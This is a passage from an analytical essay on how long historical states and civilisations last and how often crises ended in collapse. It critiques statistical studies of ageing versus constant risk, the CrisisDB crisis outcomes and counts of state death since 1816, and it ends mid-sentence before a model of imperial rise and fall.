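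The lifespans in Ciliberti's larger database also roughly fit an exponential distribution, in which the standard deviation equals the mean and the median is about 69 per cent of it. The mean was 298 years, so the median should be about 207 and the standard deviation 298. Ciliberti found a median of 210 and a standard deviation of 310.

Anders Sandberg reached the same conclusion in *The Lifespan of Civilizations* (2023), a chapter on whether societies age or collapse through bad luck. According to Sivadas, in *Statistical Nature of Civilizational Threats*, a draft of Sandberg's work found an exponential pattern in several datasets of civilisations, which Sandberg took to mean that civilisations do not age.

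Ciliberti argues that experience does not make a state safer, because its rivals have been learning too. The biologist Leigh Van Valen made a similar argument about species in 1973, and named it after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Sivadas explores a more mathematical possibility, based on the many separate threats a state faces, such as droughts, invasions and disputed successions. Even if each threat follows its own timetable, their combined timing can look random, and a state that any one of them could destroy would then face roughly the same risk every year.

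### The case for ageing

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) provided the main evidence for ageing in *The vulnerability of aging states*. They found that a state's risk of termination rose steeply over about two centuries and then levelled off. This pattern appeared both in 324 states from MOROS, dating from between 2000 BCE and 1800 CE, and in 291 polities from Seshat. Kemp, one of the researchers, gives more detail in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025).

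The researchers checked their result in two ways. They repeated the analysis without dynasties, which tend to be short-lived because families run out of heirs or quarrel over the succession, and the risk still rose with age. They also used both the earliest and the latest credible dates, which matters for states such as Byzantium. Its end could be dated to 1453, when the Ottomans took Constantinople, to 1204, when crusaders sacked the city, or even to the seventh century, when the empire lost much of its territory to the Islamic Caliphate.

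Kemp used Seshat to build MOROS, so some states must appear in both. The agreement between the two datasets is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had been compiled independently. A third list compiled without using either would be a better check.

"Ageing" is also a slightly strong word for the result. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) quotes the study's conclusion that new states seem to have "some benefit of youth", which fades over about 200 years. After that the risk stays roughly the same, so a state aged 600 would be in no more danger than one aged 250. The "shelf life" in the headline is misleading, because 200 years is only the age at which the risk stops rising, and half of the empires in Ciliberti's database lasted more than 210 years.

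The researchers suggest several reasons why states might weaken, including environmental damage, growing inequality, rulers who take too much from their subjects, and the increasing complexity Tainter describes. They also cite evidence that some early farming societies recovered more slowly from shocks before they collapsed. But lifespans alone cannot show which of these causes is responsible.

China, one of the study's regional examples, is hard to interpret. It had so few dynasties that it is easy to find support for the view that their risk of ending rises with age, or that it falls. Chi Xu, another of the researchers, said in the Washington State University release that Chinese dynasties had an upper limit of about 300 years, which Xu thought might reflect ageing. But a short list of dynasties could easily produce such a limit by chance. If 22 dynasties lasted 97 years on average and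 their risk of ending stayed constant, we would expect only about one of them to pass 300. Kemp mentions that the earlier study of 22 dynasties instead found a power law, in which a few last far longer than the rest. This usually implies that the risk falls with age.

### What the statistical tests could detect

Ciliberti compared the 168 lifespans with an exponential curve using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical gap between the observed survival curve and the fitted one. The p-value was 0.71, meaning that a sample from a truly exponential population would show a gap at least that large about 71% of the time. By convention, researchers reject a curve when the p-value is below 0.05.

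The standard version of the test assumes that the curve does not depend on the data, but Ciliberti set the curve's mean to the average of the same 168 lifespans. This narrows the gap between the curve and the data, so the p-value is too high. Statisticians have developed special tests for exponential distributions. Nikitin (2018), in *A Survey of Tests for Exponentiality with Application to Historic Data*, dates the first to 1946 and says that hundreds of papers have followed.

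Correcting for the fitted mean would probably not change the result for Ciliberti's data. With 168 empires, a p-value of 0.71 corresponds to a gap of about 5 percentage points. The standard test rejects an exponential curve at a gap of about 10 points, and the corrected test rejects it at about 8.

The more serious weakness is that these tests can easily miss ageing. In an invented example, a state's yearly risk doubles steadily over its first 200 years and then stays level, giving an average lifespan of about 298 years. The survival curve for such states is never more than about 7 percentage points from an exponential curve with the same mean. With Arbesman's 41 empires, the standard test would need a gap of about 21 points, so it would almost never detect the difference. With Ciliberti's 168 it would usually miss it, and with 324 states the chance of detection would be closer to even. Arbesman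 and Ciliberti could therefore have obtained their results even if Scheffer and colleagues were right. Ciliberti concedes in a footnote that a high p-value does not prove that the lifespans are exponential.

The close match between the mean and the standard deviation is also less informative than it looks, because it depends on two entries, Elam and the Pandyan dynasty, and compilers disagree by a thousand years about how long one of them lasted. Without these two, the standard deviation falls from 310 years to about 250, while the mean falls only to 277. This is not evidence of ageing, since removing the longest lives from a truly exponential list would have a similar effect.

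Researchers can test for ageing more directly by fitting a formula that allows it, usually the Weibull distribution, which has a second parameter that lets the hazard rise or fall with age. *Contact Inequality* (2020), a paper about meeting alien civilisations, considered the Weibull for the lifetimes of species but preferred the simpler exponential. It also reported that an exponential with a mean of 336 years fits past human civilisations well, but warned that the sample was neither representative nor unbiased. Even a Weibull fit might not have settled the argument, because its hazard either keeps rising or keeps falling, so it cannot rise for two centuries and then level off.

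### Fragile and durable states in one list

All these tests treat the states in a list as if they were alike. Vaupel and Yashin, in *The Deviant Dynamics*, pointed out that standard methods largely ignore that some members of a population are more likely than others to die, divorce, find a job or break down. The fragile members leave first, so the remaining group becomes tougher. This can make the overall risk look steady or even falling while every individual's risk is rising.

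A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. Imagine 100 fragile states, whose yearly risk of ending doubles from 1 to 2 per cent over two centuries, and 100 durable ones, whose risk doubles from 0.25 to 0.5 per cent. After 200 years, about 5 fragile states and 47 durable ones are left. The average yearly risk among surviving states is 0.63 per cent at the start, 0.69 per cent after a century and 0.64 per cent after two. A researcher who had only the combined list would conclude that a state's risk of ending does not rise with age.

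An island kingdom with good harbours and no strong neighbours probably starts with a lower risk of collapse than a steppe confederation that depends on one commander. Because states differ in this way, an exponential pattern of lifespans shows only that the average risk among surviving states stays about the same. Sandberg's conclusion that civilisations do not age therefore goes further than the lifespans justify.

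If each state had a constant risk of collapse, high for some and low for others, the overall risk would fall over time as the fragile ones disappeared. A mix of fragile and durable states therefore cannot alone explain why Scheffer and colleagues found that risk rises with age, which is a good reason to take their finding seriously. The risk may level off after two centuries because individual states stop getting weaker, or they may keep getting weaker while the survivors are increasingly the durable ones.

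Some of the rise could, however, come from short-lived states missing from the lists. MOROS includes only states whose institutions did not depend on a charismatic ruler, so it probably excludes many kingdoms that fell apart when their founder died. Archaeologists are also less likely to know about a state from 1500 BCE that lasted 20 years than one that lasted 200. Suppose that states had a constant risk of ending and an average lifespan of 250 years. About 18 per cent of them would end within 50 years. If half of those short-lived states were missing from the list, the measured figure would be only 10 per cent, and young states would look safer than they were. This could explain a low risk in the first few decades, but it less easily explains a rise that lasts for two centuries.

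On balance, the evidence favours some increase in risk during the early life of a state. It is unclear how large the increase is, or whether it reflects real decline within states or the loss of short-lived states from the record.

### Opposite findings from the same 87 civilisations

In two papers, Tony Harper draws different conclusions from the same data because he reads the survival curve differently. Both papers use Kemp's 2019 list of 87 civilisations between 3000 BCE and 1000 CE, which lasted from 14 to 1,150 years. In *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences*, Harper concludes that civilisations face a constant risk of ending, just as house sparrows face a constant risk of dying. In *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences*, he concludes that most survive for a long time and then die off quickly in old age, like humans.

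The papers also give very different half-lives, meaning the age by which half of the civilisations had ended. The constant-risk paper gives 82 years, which appears to be a mistake. Under a constant risk, the half-life is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the rate, so the paper's fitted rate of 0.0035 a year implies 0.693/0.0035, or about 198 years. The ageing paper gives about 840 years, which cannot be right either, because the curve in the constant-risk paper shows that only about six of the 87 civilisations still existed at that age.

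The two papers seem to reach opposite conclusions mostly because of how they treat the last few surviving civilisations. Both plot the number of survivors on a logarithmic scale, where a fall from two to one takes up as much space as a fall from 80 to 40. The curve for any finite list therefore drops steeply at the right-hand end, as the last members disappear. In Harper's ageing paper, the drop begins at about 1,000 years, when probably only two or three civilisations were left, and he treats it as the main evidence that old civilisations are vulnerable. In the constant-risk paper, Harper describes the final point as an outlier and reports that a straight line fits better without it.

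The other end of the curve is more interesting. The formula in the constant-risk paper is

N(t) = 106.7 × exp(−0.0035t)

where N(t) is the number of civilisations still in existence at age t. At age zero it gives about 107 civilisations, although the list has only 87, and it does not come down to 87 until about year 58. The curve starts too high because fewer civilisations ended in their early decades than a constant risk would predict. That is roughly the pattern that Scheffer and colleagues later found, in data that Harper used to argue against ageing. It is only a hint, because Harper fitted the curve to counts taken about a century apart, and a list of well-known civilisations is likely to be missing short-lived ones.

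The 2023 study is not independent evidence that states age. Marten Scheffer said in a University of Exeter statement that the idea for it came from seeing the BBC's chart of Kemp's work.

### Which figures to rely on

The average lifespan is fairly secure. Counting Rome, China and Elam in different ways gives averages between about 200 and 340 years. Kemp's average of 326 for states in general and the 336 reported in *Contact Inequality* both fall in this range. Very large empires are an exception, with an average of only 155 years according to Kemp. If an ordinary state faces a constant risk of ending, an average of 200 to 340 years implies a 25 to 40 per cent chance that it will end in a given century, or 3 to 5 per cent in a given decade.

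The wide spread of lifespans is even better supported, because it appears in every list. Of Arbesman's 41 empires, 35 lasted between 60 and 400 years, and the other six ranged from 30 to 1,000. In Ciliberti's database, lifespans range from a few years to about two thousand. They vary widely however dynasties are counted.

Whether a state's risk of ending rises with age makes little difference to a forecast. In a hypothetical case where the yearly risk doubles over two centuries and then levels off, a new state has about a 2 per cent chance of ending in its first decade, and a state older than 200 years has just under a 4 per cent chance of ending in the next decade. A constant risk with the same average lifespan gives 3.3 per cent per decade at every age. Even a forecaster who knew for certain that the risk rises with age would have no good reason to predict that a state will end in a particular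 decade.

Whether any of this applies to present-day states is more doubtful. Scheffer and colleagues say only that similar dynamics "may remain relevant today". *The Age of the State and Sociopolitical Destabilization* argues almost the opposite for the modern world: countries with a long history of statehood are much better at reforming and rebuilding than new ones. Both claims could be true, because a country can have an old tradition of government and a young regime. China has had states for thousands of years, but the People's Republic dates from 1949. A forecaster would have to choose which age to use before estimating the risk.

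The rate of collapse is the least certain figure. For any list of states, it cannot be higher than the rate of termination, but nobody can say how much lower it is until someone sorts the endings in MOROS by type.

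## How often past crises ended in collapse

A list of lifespans gives the year each state ended but leaves out the crises it survived. The Hittite kingdom, for example, survived several crises before it collapsed. A forecaster assessing a country in serious trouble needs to know how many states in similar trouble recovered. If 20 crises ended in collapse, the chance that a crisis leads to collapse could be 100 per cent or 5 per cent, depending on whether there were 20 crises in total or 400.

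A state's risk of ending depends on how often it faces a crisis and how likely each crisis is to end it. A state that faces a severe crisis every three centuries could have the same expected lifespan as one that faces a mild crisis every thirty years.

### A database of 168 crises

Daniel Hoyer, Peter Turchin and their colleagues built the Crisis Database (CrisisDB) on top of Seshat to study both kinds of outcome. Turchin helped found cliodynamics, the mathematical study of history, and in 2010 he forecast crises across the richer countries around 2020. *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2025) describes 168 crises from prehistory to the industrial age.

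The researchers define a crisis as a period of high stress, when unrest, failing institutions or political instability seem worse than in the previous fifty years or so. The definition does not require a bad ending, so it covers Japan's Meiji Restoration as well as the break-up of Mughal India. The median crisis lasted 22 years, but some ended within a year and others lasted more than two centuries. The researchers found about 250 cases by asking historians and reading widely, then left out those with too little information.

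For each crisis, coders recorded which of 15 kinds of harm occurred. These include a fall in population, an epidemic, a civil war, the killing of the ruler, the loss of the capital, conquest from outside and the break-up of the state. The severity of a crisis is the number of these 15 that occurred. The coders also looked for six kinds of reform, such as a new constitution or wider voting rights.

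### Why the figures run from 5 to 60 per cent

Turchin gave an early set of results in his book *End Times* (2023), and Dissident Voice's *Ages in Turmoil* (2025) repeats the main ones.

| Outcome | Share of crises |
|---|---|
| Revolution, civil war or both | 75% |
| Many members of the elite lost their status | nearly two thirds |
| End of the state, by conquest or break-up | 60% |
| Fall in population | 50% |
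| Assassination of the ruler | 40% |
| Major epidemic | 30% |
| Attempt to exterminate an elite group | one in six |

About half of the 168 crises in the later analysis involved a civil war, but only about 5 per cent ended in what the researchers call collapse. Either the 60 per cent figure or the 5 per cent figure would be misleading on its own about how often crises destroy a state.

The two percentages measure different things. The 60 per cent figure counts terminations, including conquests. The 5 per cent figure almost certainly comes from a variable that Seshat labels "Population Collapse", so it leaves out societies that lost their institutions but kept their people.

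Around 900 to 1000 CE, the Zapotec state ruled from Monte Albán, in southern Mexico, gave way to 15 or 20 small polities that often fought one another. People largely abandoned the hilltop capital, but the population of the surrounding valley grew. Seshat's *Crisis Consequences* marks collapse as absent in this case, although Tainter's definition would make it a collapse if it happened quickly enough. For the Wari Empire in Peru, *Crisis Consequences* marks collapse as present in a crisis of about 640 to 660, even though the empire lasted until around 1000.

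The chance that a crisis ends in institutional collapse therefore probably lies between the two figures. Kemp judges that most terminations were not collapses. If that holds for these cases, fewer than half of the 60 per cent were collapses, which puts the chance below 30 per cent.

Some of the researchers' own summaries are more alarming than their data. Hoyer, Francois and colleagues write in *Flattening the curve on societal crisis* that the "vast majority" of crises led to massive loss of life, the failure of critical institutions, civil war or even complete collapse. This is compatible with the figures only because the list includes common outcomes as well as complete collapse, which was rare.

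### Severe crises and mild ones

Hoyer and colleagues found that past crises did not follow a common course in which a few early events would help predict the rest. The outcomes were uncorrelated with one another, so knowing that assassins had killed the ruler was little help in guessing whether the population had fallen or the state had broken up.

The French Wars of Religion, in the late sixteenth century, were among the most severe crises. More than three million people died from violence, famine or disease, an assassin killed King Henry III, and the Valois dynasty ended. But France survived under a new dynasty, so a crisis can score very high on severity without ending in collapse. At the other extreme, the Inka had a disputed succession in the late fifteenth century that hardly affected anyone outside the ruling families.

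In the preprint of the same study, Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2024) report that territory, religion, administrative size and date were little help in predicting how a society's crises would turn out. Crises were no milder in the nineteenth century CE than in the Bronze Age, and they were about equally severe in every region. Crises were only slightly less severe where most people followed a major world religion.

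Crises were also slightly more severe in the second half of a polity's life. Part of this difference comes from how severity was scored, so it is not clear evidence that states weaken with age. Conquest and break-up add to the severity score and also tend to end the polity, so a crisis that includes either is likely to be the polity's last.

The lack of correlation is good evidence against any strong general rule, but it does not exclude moderate effects. Coding errors make real relationships look weaker, and some of the coding is odd. The entry for the plague of the 540s includes an estimate that 300,000 people died in Constantinople in a single year, yet the coders marked population decline as absent. The rarest outcome, population collapse, also occurred in only about eight of the 168 cases (5 per cent). If six of those collapses had happened in the larger half of the societies and two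 in the smaller half, the risk would be three times as high in the larger societies, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time.

Most crises led to no reform, and the worst were no more likely to lead to it than the mildest. In the data, reform is most clearly associated with revolution. It followed 65 per cent of the crises that included a revolution and 23 per cent of the others. This association is partly a matter of definition, because successful revolutionaries usually write a new constitution, which counts as a reform.

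### The same shock with different results

Environmental shocks did not predict collapse any better. *Navigating polycrisis* (Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Mughal Empire, Ptolemaic Egypt and medieval Japan each survived severe droughts. It also names states that fell without any obvious environmental cause, including Tang China and Romanov Russia.

Their best comparison is between the Ottoman Empire and China's last dynasty, the Qing. In the 1590s the Ottomans faced the worst drought in their history, along with famine, epidemics, foreign wars and rebellions led by provincial elites. Parts of the empire lost at least half their people between the 1580s and 1630s. The state still put down the rebellions and maintained its irrigation works and its system for distributing food and other supplies.

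The Qing had a similar system of public granaries, which helped them through serious droughts and famines in the eighteenth century. By the nineteenth century, corruption and neglect had ruined it. The population had outgrown the available farmland, and many educated men could not get an official post. One of them, Hong Xiuquan, who had repeatedly failed the entrance examinations, led the Taiping rebellion of 1850 to 1864, often described as the bloodiest civil war in history. The nineteenth-century droughts were similar to the earlier ones, but they hit a weakened state. A revolution overthrew the dynasty in 1911.

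The researchers attribute the difference to three pressures that build up over decades: falling living standards, too many people competing for elite positions, and a government running out of money. The Qing case fits this well, although Britain and other foreign powers were also attacking China by then. The researchers had not yet measured how strong these effects were across the whole database. They also concede that the theory behind these pressures was not designed to explain why one crisis ends in reform and another in civil war.

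### Rome in 494 BCE and in 133 BCE

Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) took up that question in *CRISES AVERTED* by examining four crises that ended mildly. The earliest was in Rome, and it makes a good comparison because much the same dispute later ended the Republic.

In 494 BCE, a group of plebeians, or ordinary Romans, walked out of the city and occupied a nearby hill. A few aristocratic families, the patricians, held all the high offices and much of the best land. Plebeians had to serve in the army while their farms went untended, and some who could not repay their debts fell into bondage. The dispute lasted about two hundred years, during which the patricians made a series of concessions, including officials to protect the plebeians, the abolition of debt bondage and some redistribution of land. In 287 BCE, a new law gave the plebeian assembly the power to legislate. Rome then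 had no major popular unrest for more than a century.

By the late second century BCE, poor Roman citizens were again short of land, in debt and exhausted by military service. In 133 BCE a group of senators murdered Tiberius Gracchus, a plebeian official who had tried to redistribute land. A century of intermittent civil war followed, until Augustus became the first emperor. The crisis terminated the Republic, but Roman society did not collapse.

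The researchers give three reasons why the first crisis ended better. Rome was nearly always at war with its neighbours, so the patricians needed willing soldiers. Enough patricians were ready to give up some wealth and privilege. Conquest also provided new land to distribute. By 133 BCE, however, expansion had slowed and competition within the elite had grown.

The argument about the elite is more convincing than the other two. Rome conquered Gaul and Syria during the century of civil wars, so it had foreign enemies and new land in both periods. Hoyer and colleagues describe all four societies as large, productive and expansionist, but Qing China had also expanded greatly in the eighteenth century and still fell. Because the researchers chose the four societies for having crises that ended mildly, they cannot tell how many others had the same advantages and fared worse.

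### Which way the errors push the rate

The most serious problem is that crises are easier to find when they end badly. Historians write about revolutions and fallen dynasties far more often than about disputes that came to nothing. Hoyer and colleagues mention the Medang kingdom of Indonesia, where rival ruling families of different religions avoided civil war in the eighth century. Many historians do not regard such periods as crises, and leaving them out makes crises look more dangerous than they were. If the researchers had missed one survived crisis for every crisis they found, the true share of crises that ended the state would be 30 per cent instead of 60, and the share with a population collapse would be 2.5 per cent instead of 5.

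Knowing how a crisis ended also pushes the rate up. A coder who knows that a state fell in 1400 has a reason to look for trouble in the 1380s, and will probably find some. The same trouble in a state that survived may go unnoticed. Hindsight can also link a crisis to a much later collapse. The policy brief by Hoyer and colleagues says that Egypt's Mamluk rulers built monuments instead of relieving famine and plague in the fourteenth century, and that their empire collapsed not long after the civil war that followed. In fact, the sultanate lasted until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517, about 170 years after the plague arrived.

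Hindsight can affect the record of reforms as well. England's Chartists were mostly working people who campaigned for the vote. Seshat dates their crisis to 1830–1848 and credits it with wider voting rights. *Crises Averted* dates it to 1819–1838, and *Navigating Polycrisis* to 1838–1857. Parliament extended the vote in 1832 and not again until 1867, so the period 1838–1857 includes neither extension.

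Minor crises in poorly documented societies often go unrecorded, which makes the rate of collapse look too high. Some small societies probably also collapsed without leaving enough evidence to be included, and counting them would raise the rate. Poor records also make revolts and assassinations look too rare, because archaeologists cannot identify them from abandoned buildings alone. For the end of Tiwanaku, a state in the Andes whose people abandoned its capital, the coders marked nine of the 15 kinds of harm as unknown and only three as present, compared with five present for the American Civil War. If unknown outcomes add nothing to the score, the American Civil War scores as more severe than the end of Tiwanaku, even though the United States survived.

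The lifespans of states offer a rough check on which errors are larger. Suppose states last 300 years on average and each ends in a crisis. If 60 per cent of crises were fatal, a state would face one only about every 180 years. That seems too rare, given how loosely the researchers define a crisis. Qing China, for example, had the Taiping rebellion and the revolution of 1911 within about sixty years. If crises came once a century, a third would be fatal, and if they came every fifty years, a sixth would be. Leaving out crises that states survived therefore probably distorts the figure more than leaving out collapses does, which makes 60 per cent too high.

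Even the lower figures make a crisis a useful warning. A state with an average lifespan of 300 years has about a 7 per cent chance of ending in any 22 years, the median length of a crisis. If between a sixth and a third of crises are fatal, a state in a crisis is roughly two to five times as likely to end as an average state over the same period. The state is still more likely to survive than to end, and if it does end, it is more likely to be conquered or to get a new regime than to collapse.

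## How often states have ended or failed since 1816

Researchers can name nearly every state of the past two centuries, date its beginning and end, and usually say what ended it, whereas historians know some ancient empires only from a few inscriptions. Between 1816 and 1945, a state disappeared about every three years, usually by force. Since then conquest has been very rare, but governments have lost control of their countries about as often as states used to disappear.

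### State death before and after 1945

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal made the best-known count of state deaths. She counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. This is narrower than termination because it excludes coups and changes of dynasty. Her work builds on the Correlates of War Project's list of states, which now runs to December 2024 (*State System Membership (v2024)*, 2025). Before 1920, the list includes only countries with more than 500,000 people and diplomatic missions with both Britain and France. For later years, membership of the League of Nations or the United Nations is enough.

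*The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal, 2022) reports that a state disappeared every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, when there were about a third as many states as now. About a quarter of all states died violently. An earlier article, *State Death in the International System* (Fazal, 2004), found that violent state death "virtually ceases after 1945". Knowt's student notes on that article, which have the same title, give 50 state deaths, most of them violent, among 202 states between 1816 and 2003. These figures differ slightly from the 2022 ones, perhaps because Fazal later used a longer list of states.

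A third of today's roughly 195 states is 65. One death every three years among 65 states is one for every 195 state-years, or about 0.5 per cent a year. At that rate, a state has a 5 per cent chance of dying in a decade and a 40 per cent chance in a century. The implied average lifespan of 195 years is close to Arbesman's figure for ancient empires, although he counted endings of every kind.

The number of states roughly tripled after 1945. If it averaged about 150 from 1946 to 2025, there were 12,000 state-years in that period, and about 60 states would have died at the old rate. Four of the cases Fazal discusses fit the definition of a violent death: South Vietnam in 1975, Kuwait in 1990 (for seven months), and Afghanistan and Iraq under American occupation after 2001 and 2003. That is one death per 3,000 state-years, about a fifteenth of the old rate. Adding the borderline cases of Hungary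 in 1956 and Cambodia in 1978, where the invaders installed new governments, would raise it to one in 2,000, still only about a tenth of the old rate.

Fazal's 2004 analysis found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than other states. Each rival fears that the other will take the buffer first, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland between them in this way from 1772 to 1795. A state's own power had surprisingly little to do with whether it survived.

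### States missing from the list

The rate depends on which list of states is used. *States and their International Relations Since 1816* (2020) describes a register of 482 states between 1816 and 2016, more than twice the 202 in Knowt's figures. Many of the additions are non-European states that the Correlates of War list leaves out. Dagestan, for example, lasted from 1834 to 1859 and Herat from 1829 to 1863, according to Asian Review of Books' *Before Colonization*.

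The omissions probably make the nineteenth century look safer than it was, because a list that requires diplomatic missions excludes many of the states in most danger. Britain signed treaties with Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab but never opened diplomatic missions there, and later annexed all three. Fazal found that African and Asian states with only commercial treaties were more likely to die than Latin American and Middle Eastern states that hosted European consulates and embassies. In her 2007 book, she relaxed the rule to include states that had signed treaties of alliance, commerce or navigation with Britain or France, as she explains in *State Membership in the International System*.

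About half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later became independent again, including Poland and Korea. Most of these deaths were conquests rather than collapses.

### Union, break-up and loss of control

States have also ended without being conquered. Syria joined Egypt in 1958 and left three years later, Zanzibar joined Tanganyika in 1964, and East Germany and South Yemen merged with their neighbours in 1990. The Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia broke up in the early 1990s. These seven cases and the four violent deaths bring the total since 1945 to eleven, or about one per 1,100 state-years.

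The break-ups raise the same difficulty as the Chinese dynasties. Russia took over the Soviet Union's seat at the United Nations, so a list that treats the two as one state records fourteen new countries but no state that ended. Yet the Soviet break-up was a far greater upheaval than the union of Zanzibar and Tanganyika.

Somalia presents the opposite problem. Its government fell in 1991, but it kept its seat at the United Nations and its legal borders. No other country took over its foreign policy, so it did not die by Fazal's definition. *How States Die* (Lemke 2025) redefines what a state is. According to a review by the political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, the book also covers "territorial contenders", including groups that control land without international recognition, such as Somaliland in northern Somalia.

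The US government funded the Political Instability Task Force to study and forecast state failure. *State Failure Problem Set* (Marshall, Gurr and Harff, 2019) describes the task force's data on state failure for 1955 to 2018, which include 92 ethnic wars, 75 revolutionary wars, 45 genocides or political mass killings, and 136 "adverse regime changes". An adverse regime change usually means that a country's score on a 21-point scale from autocracy to democracy fell by at least six points within three years. Sudden moves towards democracy do not count.

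About a third of the adverse regime changes, roughly 45, involved a complete or nearly complete collapse of central authority. These include revolutions and break-ups that the old government resisted, as well as failed states, whose governments could not effectively govern even half of their people and territory. Because wars and regime changes often overlap, the researchers merged events within five years of each other, which left 171 separate crises.

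The table turns these counts into rates. It assumes an average of 140 countries in the Task Force's data, or about 9,000 country-years.

| Event | Period | Number | Rate per state per year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State death, mostly violent | 1816–1945 | about 43 | 0.5% | 5% |
| Violent state death | 1946–2025 | 4 | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| End of a state by any of these routes | 1946–2025 | 11 | 0.09% | 0.9% |
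| Near-total collapse of central authority | 1955–2018 | about 45 | 0.5% | 5% |
| Adverse regime change | 1955–2018 | 136 | 1.5% | 14% |
| Any Task Force crisis | 1955–2018 | 171 | 1.9% | 17% |

Two forecasters could both use the modern record correctly and put a country's chance of "state failure" in the next decade at 17 per cent and 0.3 per cent. The figure for central authority is the closest to a rate of collapse, but probably too high, because it includes revolutions after which a new regime soon took control.

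The broader category of adverse regime change covers very different events. The Political Instability Task Force's *Consolidated Problem Set, Historical State Armed Conflicts and Regime Crises, 1955-2018* includes both Chad from 1979 to 1984, when the government collapsed during a civil war, and Bangladesh in 2018, when a court convicted the main opposition leader and the ruling party then easily won an election. Some countries appear repeatedly. Afghanistan had three adverse regime changes between 1978 and 2002, so the average rate is much too low for such countries and too high for one like Denmark.

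### Regime failure in Africa

Cherif and Barley (2010), in *Cliophysics*, studied an even milder event, a change in a country's score for autocracy or democracy. They applied reliability theory, which engineers use to predict when machines will break, to 48 African countries. They use "polity" to mean a type of regime rather than a state, and say it "fails" when the score changes, so a peaceful move to democracy can count as a failure. In their figures for 1946 to 2008, autocracies and democracies lasted a little over ten years on average, and regimes in between lasted about five.

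They then fitted a flexible curve to each country to see how the risk of failure changed with a regime's age. In about a quarter of the countries, the curve was shaped like a bathtub. The risk was high when a regime was new, fell as the government won over or defeated its opponents, and rose again as the government lost legitimacy. In at least half, the risk rose to a peak and then fell.

These shapes are weak evidence. If regimes last five to ten years, a country that became independent in 1960 would have had only about five to ten of them by 2008, and Cherif and Barley estimated three parameters from those few cases. Their totals are also inconsistent, with 11 bathtub-shaped and 27 single-peaked countries in one passage but 12 and 24 elsewhere. They report that 71.43 per cent of the bathtub-shaped countries were fragile, which is impossible with either 11 or 12 countries. Even if the curves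 are right, they describe changes of regime over a few decades, so they can't be used to test the finding by Scheffer and colleagues that the risk to pre-modern states rose over two centuries.

### Why conquest became rare

Fazal gives most of the credit to a norm against conquest, a shared rule that states should not take each other's territory by force. The United States helped write it into the UN Charter, and newly independent countries repeated it in the founding documents of bodies such as the Organization of African Unity. Invaders' behaviour after 1945 fits this explanation. For example, the Soviet Union replaced Hungary's government and the United States replaced Iraq's, but neither annexed the country. They may also have found it easier to install a friendly government than to rule directly, so their restraint does not prove that the norm worked.

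Nuclear weapons may also explain the fall, since they made war between great powers far more dangerous, and such wars had destroyed many smaller states. Trade may also have reduced the rewards of conquest, because a country can buy oil or grain without ruling the place that produces it. The Charter, nuclear weapons and the expansion of trade all date from the same few years, so the timing of the fall cannot show which mattered most.

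The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026) summarises Altman's book *Taking Territory*, which finds that large conquests have declined since 1945 but small, targeted seizures have continued. A general norm against taking land should have discouraged both. A government that mainly fears a major war would still take a small area that nobody is likely to fight over, so the finding fits an explanation based on fear of war better than one based on the norm, at least for small seizures.

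*The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), a chapter in Lemke's book, finds that state death in the developing world fell after 1945 only among territorial contenders, not among recognised states. This is a more direct challenge to the norm against conquest, which was supposed to protect weak new states. Lemke concludes that these results differ from earlier research because the book leaves out the developed world.

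Secure borders may have made state failure more common. Fazal cites the political scientist Boaz Atzili, who argues that rulers who don't fear invasion can neglect the armies and institutions that a threatened state needs. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he did not need a strong army to defend its borders. The Task Force dates the crisis of his regime and its successor to 1992–2003. If Atzili is right, the safety of states has improved less than the decline of conquest suggests.

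### Eighty years without a wave of conquest

A quiet period of 80 years is short compared with average lifespans of 200 to 340 years. A state that faced a constant risk of ending and lasted 300 years on average would have a 77 per cent chance of surviving 80 years. Most of today's states are also less than 80 years old, so nobody can yet say whether they will become more fragile in their second century.

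The record is good evidence that conquest has been rare since 1945 but much weaker evidence that it will stay rare, because state deaths can come in waves. Between 1938 and 1940, Germany and the Soviet Union ended the independence of Austria, Czechoslovakia, Poland and the three Baltic states. At the pre-1945 rate, about 60 state deaths would have occurred since 1945, but only four did. Luck could not plausibly explain that difference if each death were independent, but it could explain a long gap between waves. If waves arrived at random every 50 years on average, there would be a 20 per cent chance of an 80-year gap, and if they came once a century on average, the chance would be 45 per cent.

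The record of wars in general gives little reason to expect a lasting change. A review from PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute, finds the political scientist Bear Braumoeller "rather convincing" in arguing that the rate at which states start conflicts has not fallen steadily since 1816. Fazal's *State Death* (2007) argues that the norm against conquest depended heavily on American power and preferences, and warns that violent state death could become common again if either changed. Hathaway and Shapiro argue in *Might Unmakes Right* (2025) that President Trump's threats to use force for territory are now undermining the norm. The international law scholar Monica Hakimi says that conflicts over territory are becoming more common (*Professor Monica Hakimi on Territorial Conflict and International Law*, Columbia Law School).

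Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is the most serious recent case. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) calls it an outlier because Russia tried to take an entire sovereign country. Ukraine survived, so the invasion does not add to the count of state deaths, even though Russia seized a large area.

The count of state failures is less up to date. The Task Force data that the Center for Systemic Peace publishes end in 2018, before the Afghan government fell to the Taliban in 2021 and civil war broke out in Sudan in 2023. Both countries still exist, so a list of state deaths would not include them.

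## Models and warning signs tested on past collapses

To improve on a base rate, a forecaster needs to know what makes states fall, or what a state looks like shortly before it does. Some researchers have built mathematical models of how empires rise and fall. Others look for early-warning signals, statistical signs that may come before an abrupt change. Both groups test their methods mainly by retrodiction, which means checking whether a method reproduces events that have already happened.

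### A burden that grows until the empire shrinks

Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, describe the area of an empire with a single equation:

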